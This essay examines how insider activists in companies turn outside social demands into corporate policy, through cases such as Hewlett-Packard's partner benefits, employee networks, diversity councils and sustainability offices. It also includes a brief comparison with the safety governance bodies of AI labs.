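# Insider activists, company responsibility structures and outside pressure, from diversity councils to AI labs

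## Insider activists and the company bodies they work through

Some employees share the aims of a movement outside their company and try to turn its demands into company policy. Barbara Waugh, personnel director of the research labs at the American computer maker Hewlett-Packard (HP), tried to get the company to adopt domestic partner benefits, which would give the partners of gay employees the kind of medical cover and relocation help that married couples received. Gay rights campaigners wanted employers in general to offer these benefits, and several of HP's competitors already did. HP staff had been asking for them for a decade when the executive team rejected the proposal.

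Meyerson (2004), in *The Tempered Radicals*, describes what happened next. Waugh, who is a lesbian and has two children with her partner, first thought of resigning. She then decided that the executives were good people who had made a bad decision without seeing what it did to their staff. She sent questionnaires to gay employees and their straight friends, asking how homophobia had affected their work, and received dozens of stories. One woman, whose partner was about to have a baby, was thinking of leaving for a startup that would insure them both. Waugh made the stories into a 25-minute play. Thirteen employees performed it for the personnel managers while a chorus read out the names of competitors that already offered the benefits, and two weeks later they performed it for the chief executive. Staff put it on about 60 times in six months, and HP reversed its decision within that time.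 The story rests largely on Waugh's own recollection, and it is hard to separate the effect of the play from that of the competitors' offers.

### Who counts as an insider activist

An insider activist is an employee who pursues a social cause within the company and is not simply carrying out its strategy. Researchers use many other names for roughly the same role. Kump, Heucher and Soderstrom, in *Insider Social Change Agents*, treat "insider activist" and "social intrapreneur" as synonyms for their own term, and the University of Groningen's *Catalyzing Change from Within* (2024) adds "champion", "internal reformer" and "outsider within".

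The definition depends mostly on its words about strategy. Meyerson's examples include Rick Fox, who ran a Shell oil platform in the Gulf of Mexico and got its leadership team to adopt five goals. These included nobody getting hurt and protecting the environment, but also "every drop of oil as fast as possible". Shell would presumably have wanted most of that anyway, so Fox is at best a borderline case. A sustainability manager can be an insider activist too if she pushes for more than the job requires, but the job title alone isn't enough. *Defining occupational activism in an era of corporate social responsibility*, an August 2026 conference paper, warns that researchers who apply the label to every job connected with social change lose what made it useful.

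*The Effect of Insider Versus Outsider Activism* (2025) distinguishes whistleblowers, who usually act alone and report illegal or immoral practices to an authority, from activists, who often work together. The same person can be both.

Campaigners outside a company often skip governments and press the company directly, with boycotts, protests or bad publicity. Scholars call this private politics. An insider who sympathises with such a campaign may become a broker, carrying demands and information between two groups that do not deal with each other directly. The link can be informal. According to *Embedded Activism to Develop Climate Solutions* (2025), employees' identities outside work often inspire the concerns they raise inside the company.

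### Diversity councils, sustainability offices and ethics committees

Insiders who want a policy changed usually have to find somewhere to raise the issue. A responsibility structure is a standing post, office, committee or written policy that makes someone in a company answerable for a social or safety goal.

Companies commonly have two bodies for diversity work. A diversity council is a committee, usually of managers, that sets goals for hiring, promotion and the treatment of staff and tracks progress towards them. An employee network, or employee resource group, is a company-recognised group of staff who share an identity or a concern. HP's Gay and Lesbian Employee Network, whose members passed Waugh's script around, is an example. Networks differ in their standing. In France, according to NEOMA's *Insiders and outsiders* (2026), they can register as non-profit associations inside a company,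 which gives them legal standing and formal channels to management.

A sustainability office, which some companies call corporate social responsibility, is a department whose staff are paid to improve the company's environmental or social conduct. Volunteers often organise around the same issues. *No job title required* (Alt, Heucher and Soderstrom, 2026) describes Drew Wilkinson, who joined Microsoft as a paralegal and helped create an internal sustainability community that grew to more than 10,000 members. Volunteers can perhaps speak more freely than sustainability managers, who have a budget and a place in meetings.

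An ethics committee reviews particular projects, products or decisions against a set of principles. Some committees can only advise while others can withhold approval, which matters far more than what they are called.

### Tempered radicals

Meyerson and Scully (1995), in *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change*, called people in Waugh's position "tempered radicals". These people are committed both to an employer and to a cause, community or ideology at odds with the employer's dominant culture. They are "tempered" in that they are moderate, have been toughened like steel, and have a temper.

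Meyerson and her co-author drew on interviews, conversations, archival reports and their own reflections, since they saw themselves as tempered radicals too. Meyerson recalls that the research began with 30 interviews, with neurosurgeons, college officials, executives and secretaries among the participants. These sources are useful for learning what the position is like from the inside, but they are a poor guide to how often it works, because there is no comparison with employees who kept quiet or left. For a later book, Meyerson interviewed 182 people in three companies and another 56 professionals who called themselves change agents. This is a much larger sample, but people who describe themselves that way have probably had some success.

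Meyerson and Scully describe a lasting ambivalence. Colleagues find the tempered radical too radical, fellow activists find her too conservative, and either side may suspect that she is putting on an act. Meyerson and Scully reply that she holds both identities sincerely. She is often isolated, and the isolation tends to get worse as she rises. Glessmer, who recognised herself in the paper, gives an unplanned illustration in her blog post *Currently reading Meyerson & Scully (1995)*. She wrote a long paragraph about her own experience and then left it out, so as not to risk the insider standing she had worked for.

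The paper describes two main tactics. One is to collect small wins, which are limited, low-risk changes that show how much change the organisation will accept. Meyerson's later article gives a typical series: an employee got recycling bins put under desks, then computers that shut down automatically, then fair-trade coffee, and people began to talk about conservation. The other tactic is local, spontaneous and authentic action, which mostly means behaving in the moment as someone who belongs to both worlds. A manager who took Jewish holidays off against the custom of his office made it easier for others to do the same, and the company eventually wrote a policy for it. Tempered radicals also keep up friendships on both sides and continue to speak the language of each, as a broker needs to do.

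Insider activists risk co-optation, in which an organisation brings critics inside in a way that blunts their criticism. Meyerson suggested in 2004 that small wins may be the best antidote, because each one reminds the insider what she stands for. But the 1995 paper concedes that small wins are slow, and that someone who picks them as opportunities arise may end up following change and lose sight of the larger problem. That looks a lot like co-optation. An employee with ten small wins may feel faithful to the cause while the company goes on as before, and neither text offers a test for whether she has avoided co-optation.

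Meyerson thinks small wins are not enough when the target is large and specific, such as a major policy or a shift of resources, and that employees then need to act together. She lists three conditions that help them do so: an immediate threat or opportunity, an existing structure to organise through, and a shared way of framing the problem.

### Issue selling

Management scholars had a separate account of how employees influence their superiors, which Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford set out in 1993 in *Selling Issues to Top Management*. Issue selling means persuading senior managers to give an issue attention and resources. Senior managers' attention is limited, so success depends a good deal on how the seller frames the issue, whom she involves, and whether she raises it privately or in a meeting.

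MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization* summarises a 2001 study in which researchers asked 42 middle managers at a non-profit hospital to describe times they had tried to draw top managers' attention to an issue. The researchers defined an issue as any event, development or trend that could affect the hospital's performance.

Under that definition the issue belongs to the organisation from the start, and nobody outside is asking for anything. Waugh's play fits part of the model very well, since it cited lost productivity, possible resignations and the names of competitors. The model is less useful for explaining where the demand came from or why staff kept raising it for ten years. It also does not obviously account for a person who would want the benefits even if they cost HP money. Once managers show that an issue does not affect performance, someone selling it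 has a reason to stop, whereas an activist looks for another argument.

Studying how one employee tries to persuade one boss can miss a campaign that spans many employers. The University of Groningen describes a study by Rich DeJordy and colleagues of employee activists in Minneapolis–St. Paul who campaigned in the mid-1990s for domestic partner benefits across 24 organisations. The activists learned from earlier efforts, borrowed approaches and had influence beyond their own employers.

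### What insiders know and what they can lose

In their 2016 review, *Social Activism in and around Organizations*, Forrest Briscoe and Abhinav Gupta place activists on a spectrum from insiders, such as employees, to outsiders, such as independent campaign groups, according to how much they know about their target and how much they depend on it for resources. Employees know a lot about their company and depend on it heavily. E-International Relations' *Why Do Some Social Movements Succeed While Others Fail?* summarises the argument that insiders suit their tactics to this position by putting existing company processes to new uses, appealing to decision makers' personal values and building coalitions. Protesters who need not fear reprisal are more likely to use disruptive tactics.

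Waugh's other campaign at HP shows both the advantage and the risk of working from inside. In the late 1990s she was organising the company's first conference on sustainability, a subject so unfamiliar that one top executive assumed it meant sustaining profits. Eight months into the planning, HP cancelled all conferences to save money. Waugh knew the company well enough to find a way round this. Several speakers came from important customers, so she renamed the event a "customer visit", removed every poster that called it a conference, and told staff by voicemail and e-mail that anyone could come. About 150 people met in September 1998. An outside campaigner could hardly have thought of this plan, but Waugh also faced a risk that an outsider would not. HP's head of product stewardship called to warn her that she would be "really at risk" if she went on.

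Employee activists often face consequences less severe than dismissal. *Cultivating dispersed collectivity* lists social exclusion and ridicule among the things they face. Anger drives many outside campaigns but seems to serve insiders badly. Brayden King, who worked on the research reported in Kellogg Insight's *Why Anger Gets in the Way of Employee Activism*, says that what mobilises activists does not mobilise employees in the same way.

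Insiders can also be disruptive, and outsiders cooperative. NEOMA's account of French campaigns for LGBT rights at work describes insiders threatening a company's reputation and outsiders offering it friendly advice. This suggests that depending on a company discourages insiders from disruption but doesn't rule it out. Each group also affects how managers see the other's demands. Movement scholars call it a radical flank effect when a movement's extreme wing helps or harms its moderates, and managers will usually see an insider as one of the moderates.

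*Catalyzing action on social and environmental challenges* (Heucher, Alt and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on whether insiders' efforts achieve much. It combines five fields that had developed separately: employee activism, issue selling, tempered radicalism, social intrapreneurship and "micro-corporate social responsibility", which studies responsibility at the level of individual employees. It sorts insiders' efforts by the people involved, the issues, the places, the activities and the outcomes. The review covered 409 articles, according to the Erb Institute's *Insider social change agents can spur action on urgent societal issues*.

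The review's main finding is that most of the research concerns small wins that stayed inside one organisation, and few scholars have followed what became of them. Meanwhile, 95 percent of S&P 500 companies have publicly committed to positive social change, but most corporate efforts remain symbolic and peripheral. This gap between announced policy and practice is usually called decoupling. Alt (2024), in *Driving change from within*, adds that researchers know too little about the people who block change, although insiders meet them constantly. The review can therefore show that insiders sometimes win and roughly how they do it, but it cannot give a success rate because researchers seldom write case studies about employees who tried and gave up.

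### From outside demand to company policy

The five steps below simplify the route a demand takes, and none of these scholars proposed them in this form.

1. People outside the company make a demand. With domestic partner benefits these were gay rights campaigners, and by the time HP decided, other employers had already given way.
2. An insider restates the demand in the firm's terms. Waugh turned a claim about equal treatment into one about morale, productivity and staff who might leave.
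3. The restated demand reaches a body entitled to consider it. At HP it went to the personnel managers and then to the chief executive and his staff. At a large Swiss bank, in another of Meyerson's cases, a trainee she calls David Welton used a "future leaders" programme, whose members met top executives every year, to propose an audit of the bank's social conduct.
4. Someone with authority decides. HP's executives reversed themselves, and the bank's executives approved the audit and set up a task force under Welton and a colleague.
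5. Staff carry out the decision and somebody checks. Meyerson's account of the HP benefits ends with the reversal, and her account of the bank ends as the task force begins.

Real cases take these steps out of order or repeat them, but the list shows where things tend to go wrong. Restating a demand can shrink it. Alt and colleagues warn that when insiders must justify everything by existing business measures, the most ambitious ideas "can get trimmed before they're ever tried". Decoupling happens at the last step, after the announcement, when outside attention may have moved on. Insiders can help at that step with what scholars call implementation resources, ready-made tools such as a training module, guide or charter that let a company carry out a commitment. Lisa Buchter's 2021 study of activists in French companies is about these resources.

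AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have counterparts to all three structures. The closest to a sustainability office is the staff who apply a lab's safety framework, its published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic, for example, created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee its framework. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council and the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board resemble ethics committees, though their powers differ. The loosest match is between employee networks and teams of safety researchers. Some of these researchers share the worries of campaigners outside, but their teams do a job for the company and have no recognised role as a voice for staff. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works within a lab with access close to that of its own staff, is closer to a resident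 auditor than to any of these.

People who study or practise insider activism disagree about how formal company bodies affect it. Some think these bodies help insiders, because a council or office obliges managers to hear a demand and leaves written commitments that staff can hold them to. Others think they weaken insiders by taking up their time and turning their demands into work the company can comfortably manage. A third group thinks insiders' real power lies in collective action and resignation, as in the November 2018 walkout by twenty thousand Google employees that opens Davis and Kim's *Social Movements*.

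## The case for structures: diversity councils and employee networks

*Working It Out* (Raeburn, 2004) reports that in 1990 no major US company insured the partners of its lesbian and gay employees. By June 2006, 263 of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, did so, according to CNN Money (2006), citing the Human Rights Campaign, a gay rights organisation. Most of the companies in Raeburn's study that made the change did so only after a group of lesbian, gay and bisexual employees had pressed for it. This is the best-documented evidence for the view that formal structures help insiders.

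The argument is that an employee who raises a demand alone has to find someone senior who will listen, and she risks her standing each time she tries. If she leaves, the demand may be dropped. In a recognised network, she can raise it with colleagues, who can keep asking after she gives up. A council raises the subject with managers at regular meetings, where it is awkward for them not to answer. Once the company has put something in writing, staff can quote it back. This can work even if managers don't share the movement's aims, as long as they dislike breaking a promise in front of their staff.

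### How employee networks won partner benefits

Same-sex partner benefits spread slowly at first. Anteby and Anderson, in *Shifting landscape of LGBT Org Research*, report that two Fortune 500 companies offered them in 1992, and the Human Rights Campaign counted 28 in about 1996. Nearly all of the growth therefore came in the following ten years. By 2006 many companies also offered benefits beyond insurance, such as bereavement leave when a partner died or help with adoption.

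For *Changing corporate America from inside out* (2004), Raeburn surveyed 94 companies, some with gay networks and some without, interviewed ten executives and people from 69 networks, and did three case studies. The companies without networks make her evidence stronger than Meyerson's interviews, which had no comparison group. In her account, the networks formed and spread when conditions favoured them in national politics, the wider gay movement, the media and the workplace, and she doesn't claim that they brought about change alone. The book covers influences from outside the company and conditions within it in separate chapters before it turns to employee activism.

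Her main finding is that employees pressed first and the company changed its policy afterwards. That order doesn't quite show that the pressure caused the change, because a company where gay staff felt safe enough to form a network in 1992 was probably more likely to offer same-sex partner benefits anyway. *Adoption of Same-Sex Partner Health Benefits by Corporations*, a statistical study of Fortune 500 companies, gives some evidence that the networks did have an effect. It found that companies with such a network adopted the benefits at a faster rate.

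Raeburn also found that new networks seemed to form more slowly after 1995, just when the number of companies offering the benefits began to climb steeply. Perhaps the existing networks were now winning campaigns they had started years before. Companies may also have begun to copy each other and needed less pushing, in which case the networks deserve more credit for the first few dozen adoptions than for the next two hundred.

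UConn Today's *LGBT Advocacy Within Companies Works* reports that workplace activism often changed an employer's policies before any government required it. The finding comes from the sociologist Mary Bernstein, who reviewed data from hundreds of corporations, law firms and non-profit organisations with two collaborators.

### Why it mattered which company adopted

Companies watched each other, and some adoptions were more influential than others. In a 2008 study of how partner benefits spread among Fortune 500 companies between 1990 and 2005, Forrest Briscoe and Sean Safford distinguished companies known for giving way to activists from those known for resisting them.

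When a company known to yield to activists adopted the benefits, managers elsewhere learned little, because they could put it down to pressure. They had reason to think the benefits were now safe when a known resister adopted them. According to the summary in *Do women advance equity* (2016), adoption by traditional and resistant firms is particularly influential because it signals that the policy is no longer contentious. Briscoe and Safford called this the "Nixon in China" effect, after the anti-communist president who could visit communist China without looking soft on communism.

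Raeburn counts the companies where a network won, which treats all of those wins as equal. But a win at a conservative manufacturer may have reassured many other employers, while a win at a liberal software company may have changed only that company. Gay employees would also have found it hardest to start a network at companies like the manufacturer, where they had the most to lose, so the structures are probably weakest in the companies whose adoption matters most.

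Transition-related health care for transgender employees came later and spread somewhat differently. The Human Rights Campaign, which scores employers every year in its Corporate Equality Index, required companies to cover this care or lose what they had gained from a good score. Ghosh (2021) followed 456 Fortune 500 companies from 2008 to 2017 and found that those affected by the new requirement, and by other pressure from the LGBT workplace movement, were the most likely to adopt the benefits. Comparing the combinations of conditions behind early and late adoption, he found that forces from the movement largely explained early adoption, while insider activism and imitation explained later adoption.

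So insiders did not always move first. In Ghosh's cases an outside organisation had already built a scoring system that companies cared about, and employees could then point to the score. But the index also depended on insiders, who acted as brokers between the Human Rights Campaign and their employers. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, the campaign works with employee groups at all major companies to collect information about company policies and push for better ones.

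### Partner benefits in five steps

With partner benefits, different people did most of the work at each of the five steps from outside demand to company policy.

The movement made the demand and also changed the environment in which companies decided. *Do women advance equity* notes in its review of earlier research that firms with headquarters in a state or city that had passed an anti-discrimination law or a domestic partner ordinance were more likely to introduce gay-friendly policies. The movement's lists of companies that had adopted the benefits also helped, because employees could show them to their own managers.

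Employee networks restated campaigners' demand for equality in terms of recruitment, retention and equal pay for equal work. Waugh's play at HP did the same on stage. By 2006 this had worked well enough that the corporate side was using the same language, as in the line "We can't afford to turn our back on anyone in the talent pool" from CNN Money's article.

A council can help at the third step, when someone entitled to consider the demand has to take it up. *Inclusion councils* (Troiano and Hughes, 2025), a guide from the workplace research organisation Catalyst, describes such a council as an advisory board on talent and culture and recommends that it have the support of top leaders, a charter, goals, and measures of progress. A council like that can ask what a benefit would cost, report the answer to executives, and put the item on the next agenda if nobody replies. But its role is to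 advise, and the case for councils rests more on their purpose than on their results. There is little evidence that they contributed to partner benefits, which Raeburn credits to groups of employees.

Executives made the decision, but at this stage networks and councils could make refusing more awkward than accepting. Other companies' choices also mattered a great deal.

The last step, carrying out the policy, was easier than it usually is. Once the benefits department has rewritten the insurance plan, an employee's partner either has cover or doesn't, and the couple will know the first time they make a claim. A company would find it hard to announce this policy and then not carry it out. Partner benefits are therefore a favourable example for anyone arguing that structures work. Most of what diversity councils promise, such as an inclusive culture or fair treatment, is much easier to announce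 without acting on.

### The groups left in the ellipsis

French companies in the mid-2000s used that leeway. *Escaping the Ellipsis of Diversity* (Buchter, 2020; in print 2021) begins with their diversity policies, many of which expressed a commitment to "gender, disability, age . . ." and stopped there. Activists argued that the companies did nothing for the minorities left unnamed in the ellipsis.

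Buchter used web archives and interviews to trace how LGBT activists responded to this. They mostly built free implementation resources that already contained the changes they wanted, rather than campaigning for better wording. Corporations used these resources to flesh out their commitments and run programmes for LGBT employees.

A company has obvious reasons to accept a training course written by activists. A diversity manager with a broad commitment to fulfil and little knowledge of homophobia at work can write a course from nothing, pay a consultant, or use theirs. If she uses theirs, the activists have decided what the company's commitment means, though they had no authority to decide anything. They have also removed two common excuses for inaction, that the company doesn't know what to do and that it can't afford it.

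One example of this material is the *Livre blanc* (2011), a white paper from L'Autre Cercle, a French non-profit founded in 1997. It defines homophobia, lesbophobia and transphobia, summarises the association's own surveys, and covers harassment and its effects on health. A long section discusses the dilemma of being visible at work, including during recruitment and on social networks. A personnel department could take much of the content for a training day from it.

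The association also has a charter for employers. L'Autre Cercle's *The French Reference for LGBT+ Diversity in The Workplace* reports that more than 280 organisations with about 2.5 million employees have signed it since 2013. That is more than double the number in October 2019, when the consultancy Oliver Wyman became the 133rd signatory, according to its *Paris Office Has Signed The LGBT+ Charter Of Commitment*. The first commitment on Oliver Wyman's list, to create an inclusive environment, is about as vague as the policies Buchter started from. Some versions of the charter are more specific. L'Autre Cercle's *Higher Education LGBT+ Charter* (2022) commits universities to train the people who handle recruitment, evaluation and careers, to include LGBT+ themes in internal communications and to name an LGBT+ sponsor. An employee can check whether there is a sponsor much more easily than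 whether the environment is inclusive.

Buchter also argues that once companies had adopted the activists' material, activists used it to denounce superficial commitments and homophobic behaviour by fellow employees, which compelled organisations to change. A company that has adopted a programme has agreed on what doing the job properly would involve, so its own staff can point out when it isn't doing it. This directly answers the worry about decoupling, because insiders can use the gap between commitment and practice to press for change.

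Web archives are good evidence of what activists published and when, and they don't depend on anyone's memory of their own influence. They are weaker evidence of how many companies ignored the material, because a personnel department that deletes an activist's e-mail leaves no trace in an archive. The study can therefore show how this kind of influence works much better than how often it succeeds.

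A later study, Buchter's *Militer de l'intérieur* (2023), bears more directly on whether recognition tames activists. It follows five LGBT networks in French companies and public administrations over time, using their archives and interviews. The networks built their own prevention and awareness services and used their employers' professed commitment to diversity as leverage. As they gained visibility and legitimacy, they widened their demands and denounced their employers' inaction more vigorously. This suggests that formal recognition does not reliably soften activists. However, Buchter describes the actions they proposed as moderate or reformist, and networks that lasted long enough to leave archives may be hardier than most.

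The same method did not work equally well for everyone. *Companies Can Do Better than the Law* (Buchter, 2019) compares LGBT activists seeking parental leave for same-sex parents, disability activists seeking to have companies implement a quota, and Muslim activists seeking accommodations at work. Buchter starts from the theory that managers steer anti-discrimination law away from its social purpose as they turn it into company rules. She argues that insiders can sometimes steer it back, and that their success depends on how prescriptive the law is, whether union representatives are powerful and agree with them, how much the company's reputation is at stake, and how much legal expertise and informal influence the activists have. A diversity policy that mentions everyone may still do very little for a group without these advantages.

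Buchter (2019), in *Repolitiser la diversité*, suggests one reason, which is that diversity policies are "à la carte" and attention to some categories dilutes attention to others. She also finds that insiders who defend one cause, unlike diversity managers, who cover every category, can make programmes political again when companies had designed them largely for their reputation. On this evidence, a diversity office is more useful to a movement when there are activists near it with specific demands.

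### Networks that linked employers

Members of an employee network also know people outside their own company. In *Inhabited ecosystems*, DeJordy, Scully and colleagues (2020) studied how activists at 24 organisations in Minneapolis–St. Paul kept up their campaign for partner benefits through years in which many employers refused. The activists learned from earlier efforts, borrowed approaches and helped one another restart stalled efforts. They also built solidarity, shared skills and extended the movement to new places.

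*Inhabited Ecosystems*, a summary from the University of Rhode Island, calls the result an "activism alliance." It also reports the researchers' advice that today's employees treat a setback as a chance to rethink their focus, tactics and partners.

A network that fails to change its own company may still teach another network how to succeed. This benefit supports the case for structures, but a single company's records would miss it. Recognition presumably helps, since employees can more easily find their counterparts at other firms if those groups have a name and an address. The claim is hard to test, though, because DeJordy and colleagues hold that even exploratory or incomplete efforts build the capacity for larger change, so almost any failed campaign would count as a contribution. A sceptic would want to know how many of the 24 organisations changed their policies, and how much sooner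 they did so than similar employers in a city without such an alliance.

French activists divided the work among organisations in a similar way. *How Activists Collaboratively Divide the Labor of Making Change* (Buchter and Lobbedez, 2025) examined eight activist organisations, some inside employers and some outside, and found four shared strategies. The groups amplified each other's actions, compelled organisations to respond, threatened reputations, and produced and spread data, which the paper calls "datactivism". Outside groups could publish rankings of companies, while insiders knew where a company's practice fell short of its promises. NEOMA describes data as the fuel for the other three strategies, because it lends credibility to insiders' demands and gives outsiders something to publish.

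### The umbrella of management

A network needs management to give it some protection, and management can ask for something in return. For *Passion with an umbrella*, Scully and Segal (2002) interviewed 39 activists from nine grassroots groups in one 900-person division of a high-technology company. The activists wanted changes that questioned power relations at work and connected to wider social problems, and they had to manage risks to both their careers and their cause. The umbrella of the title is management's support, which both protected and constrained them.

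Scully and Segal draw on the activists' own accounts of their concerns, language and tactics. They do not try to show that the groups succeeded or to compare activists with employees who stayed quiet. They conclude that local, fragmented efforts matter, and ask other scholars to be neither too optimistic about employee activism nor too cynical about the way it can serve co-optation. This modest defence of structures seems about right for the evidence they had. They also identify the weak point of these structures, which is that managers control the protection they give activists and can withdraw it.

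### Whether the gains last

Exxon took over Mobil in December 1999. Mobil had banned anti-gay discrimination and offered partner benefits. Whatever its staff had done to win those policies, the decision now belonged to executives who had never agreed to them, and the new company revoked both. Knowledge at Wharton's *Booming economy encourages more gay friendly companies* (2000) reports that a shareholder proposal to offer the benefits got 8.2 percent of the vote the following June, up from 5.9 percent at Exxon's meeting the year before.

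A related objection is that companies only follow public opinion, so networks get the credit for changes that were coming anyway. Rice Business' *Corporate activism tends follow not lead social change* describes research finding that Fortune 500 companies typically speak out only after public opinion has shifted or a court has ruled. That research covers public statements, however, not benefits. CNN Money pointed out in 2006 that 27 states had voted on same-sex marriage and all but one had banned it, and that more than half of the Fortune 500 were by then insuring same-sex partners. Many large companies had moved ahead of the voters on this issue, which is hard to explain by public opinion and somewhat easier to explain by pressure from their own staff.

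The corporate retreat from diversity programmes has been a much larger test than Exxon. It began with an outside campaign in June 2024, when the conservative activist Robby Starbuck attacked Tractor Supply, a chain of rural stores, for its diversity and climate policies. Within weeks the company said it would drop its diversity roles and goals, stop sending data to the Human Rights Campaign, and refocus its employee groups on mentoring, networking and supporting the business. In July Deere, the tractor maker, restricted its networks to much the same activities. In August Lowe's, a chain of hardware stores, said it would merge its separate networks into one organisation, and Ford said it would leave the Human Rights Campaign's Corporate Equality Index.

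In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal contractors to certify that they ran no diversity programmes that broke anti-discrimination law. In March the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law at work, and the Justice Department warned that limiting an employee network to one protected group could be illegal. The retailer Target ended its diversity goals and stopped taking part in outside diversity surveys in January 2025, and customers who wanted the programmes back organised a boycott. Costco's board refused to make similar cuts, and more than 98 percent of the votes at its shareholder meeting that month went against a proposal aimed at its diversity programme. Costco's shareholders sided with management, as Exxon's had in 2000 when they voted for the opposite policy.

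Starbuck's campaigns were a form of private politics that gay rights groups had also used, but he threatened companies with bad publicity to push them in the opposite direction. His campaigns also disabled the mechanism that Ghosh had found. The Human Rights Campaign could influence companies by changing what a good score required, but only while companies wanted the score. Once Ford stopped taking part, an employee there could no longer tell her managers that a policy would lose the company points.

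The networks mostly survived, but with a smaller role. This fits Scully and Segal's picture fairly well, as employees kept the company's protection on condition that they talked about mentoring and recruitment. A group limited to those topics could not easily run a campaign like Waugh's at HP. French networks registered as associations are perhaps better placed, because an employer cannot dissolve them by withdrawing its support, though it can still stop using their training.

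When Tractor Supply, Deere, Lowe's and Ford announced their retreats, they left health insurance for same-sex spouses alone. The Supreme Court had legalized same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015 and ruled in 2020 that federal employment law protects gay workers, so an employer who did what Exxon did would face a lawsuit. Partner benefits had moved from company policy into contracts and then, in effect, into law. The charters, scores, goals and training courses remained company policy, and they lasted as long as managers thought it safer to keep them than to drop them.

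Briscoe and Safford studied the adoption of policies, not their abandonment, but their reasoning may apply here as well. If managers see a resister's conversion as a sign that a policy has become safe, they could see the withdrawal of a well-known supporter like Target, which had been selling Pride merchandise for years, as a sign that it has become dangerous.

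## The case for structures: sustainability and social responsibility offices

A sustainability manager is paid to work on issues that members of an employee network have to fit around their own jobs. She often has a budget, she has a reason to be in the meeting, and the company will probably look for a replacement if she leaves. But her employer also defines her job, and can decide that it doesn't include an issue she cares about.

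Campaigners have sometimes asked for sustainability posts because they knew they themselves would leave. *We're Not Like Those Crazy Hippies* (Augustine 2021) describes how students at North American universities pressed for sustainability managers. In 2005 students at Carleton College complained in a report that the campus movement soon died out whenever a leader graduated. In 2009 the new president of Northwestern University received 1,500 postcards asking for a full-time sustainability post, and the university created one. The first coordinators had started work at Dartmouth College and Oregon State University in 2004, and by 2016 American and Canadian higher education had an estimated 2,000 sustainability professionals.

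Companies also create these posts to improve their image. An interviewee in Kellogg Insight's *Corporate Activism Yesterday, Today, and Tomorrow* argues that posts created for this reason can still help a movement, because some of the executives who sit on the new committees become champions of the cause. A company may also hire a head of "global citizenship" from a campaign group, who then fights for those issues from inside.

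### Translating a moral claim

Much of the job is restating a movement's moral claims as matters of cost, risk or reputation. Suppose campaigners say that a company is wrong to buy from a factory that poisons a river. A sustainability manager can tell the head of purchasing that a regulator may close the factory, and the head of communications that a newspaper may print photographs of the pollution. Neither has to care about the river, because these concerns are already part of their jobs. The manager can then ask each of them for something within their power, such as a new clause in the supplier's contract.

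Wickert and de Bakker (2018), in *Pitching for Social Change*, studied corporate social responsibility managers in this position. Earlier work on issue selling had paid little attention to sellers whose colleagues care little about the moral side of an issue. Translating an issue doesn't require dropping the moral argument. In the comparative case study *Working the net*, insider activists combined the movement's reasoning that the world needs to change with the company's reasoning that it has to manage risks.

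Girschik (2020), in *Shared Responsibility for Societal Problems*, followed one attempt at translation over several years at Novo Nordisk, a Danish drug company that held 26 percent of the world insulin market in 2014. Between 2011 and 2017, a team in its stakeholder engagement group published nine reports, called Blueprints for Change, on the company's work against diabetes in different countries. Girschik analysed all nine, spent 14 days observing the team while it prepared the report on Indonesia, and discussed the work with its members in later meetings. Because the reports recorded what the team thought at each date, she didn't have to rely on people's memories of how their views had changed.

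Top management had asked the team to measure what the company's spending on social responsibility achieved. The first reports, on China and the United States, did roughly that, and treated patients and doctors as people who benefited from the company's investments. The team then visited Bangladesh, where the local subsidiary worked with a charity whose head, Professor Khan, ran diabetes courses that doctors took at their own expense. Cutting the price of insulin there had not raised sales, because the obstacle was distribution. The team concluded that the company depended on local partners, and began to describe diabetes care as a responsibility the company shared with governments, doctors and patient groups.

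The team still had to interest managers elsewhere in the company, and its own budget was under pressure. Its members had noticed that top managers wanted growth for the least effort, so they worked out how many people would ever get treatment, how many of those would get insulin, and how many would get Novo Nordisk's insulin. By 2014 more subsidiaries wanted a report than the team could write. Girschik compares the business case to a Trojan horse because it got the activists into business decisions, where they could widen what managers counted as business.

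Whether these people were activists is debatable. Girschik argues that they were, because they questioned the company's dominant objectives and wanted to enlarge its responsibilities. But every newly diagnosed patient was a possible customer, so advancing their cause could also increase the company's sales. The warning in an August 2026 conference paper against using the label too widely could apply to this team. Translation would be much harder for someone at an oil company whose movement wants the company to sell less oil.

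Girschik herself calls the case exceptional. In 2004, Novo Nordisk had written into its bylaws a commitment to social and environmental results as well as financial ones. She expects that in companies without such a commitment, insiders would have to spend their energy protecting their own positions and might never start talking to outsiders.

### Using outside criticism as evidence

An ordinary employee who passes on a campaigner's complaint can look disloyal, but someone who works in stakeholder engagement collects complaints as part of her job and can present them to managers as information about the market.

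Unlike in Bangladesh, Novo Nordisk did not sell discounted generic insulin in Indonesia, and the country's diabetes specialists contested its market strategy. The subsidiary's financial manager complained that if the company refused to fund a project, the specialists would ask its French competitor Sanofi. The Blueprint team interviewed officials, doctors and patients and listed 63 problems with diabetes care. Its members concluded that the company's poor standing in Indonesian society was one of the main barriers it faced. Several of the specialists and officials later endorsed the team's report at a public launch.

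The team and the subsidiary's general manager had agreed to see the most influential people one at a time, write the report, and only then bring them together. The general manager said this was "to avoid trouble". The plan let criticism into the company, but the critics did not meet the company as a group until the report was finished. A campaigner would have reason to be suspicious of that, although the doctors who took part seem to have got a fuller account of their problems into print than they would have alone.

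Research on issue selling has mostly looked at the seller and the buyer inside the company. De Roo, Wickert and colleagues (2025), in *From seller to broker*, also include people outside it. They studied corporate social responsibility managers, the colleagues expected to carry out the policies, and external stakeholders, and asked when and how managers engage with outsiders to sell an issue inside the company. They call a manager who does this an "issue broker". Hearing from all three groups is an improvement on studies that rely on the sellers, who tend to remember their own part in a success.

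### Winning over other departments

A sustainability manager rarely runs the departments that buy, make and sell things, so she needs allies who do. Wickert and de Bakker describe a relational approach, in which the manager builds relationships with colleagues rather than depending on one good presentation to the board. According to IÉSEG's *How to "sell" CSR in large companies*, which draws on an interview with de Bakker, people at every level of a company have to accept CSR before it leads to action. One of the two questions in Wickert and de Bakker's study was how these managers see themselves and their roles, so it is better evidence of what the managers think they are doing than of what their companies did as a result.

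For *Organizational structure from interaction*, Soderstrom and Weber (2020) collected field data for 18 months at a large biomedical company that wanted to become more sustainable. Some issues ended up in formal structures and procedures while others faltered. They attribute the difference to the quality of the interactions among the staff involved.

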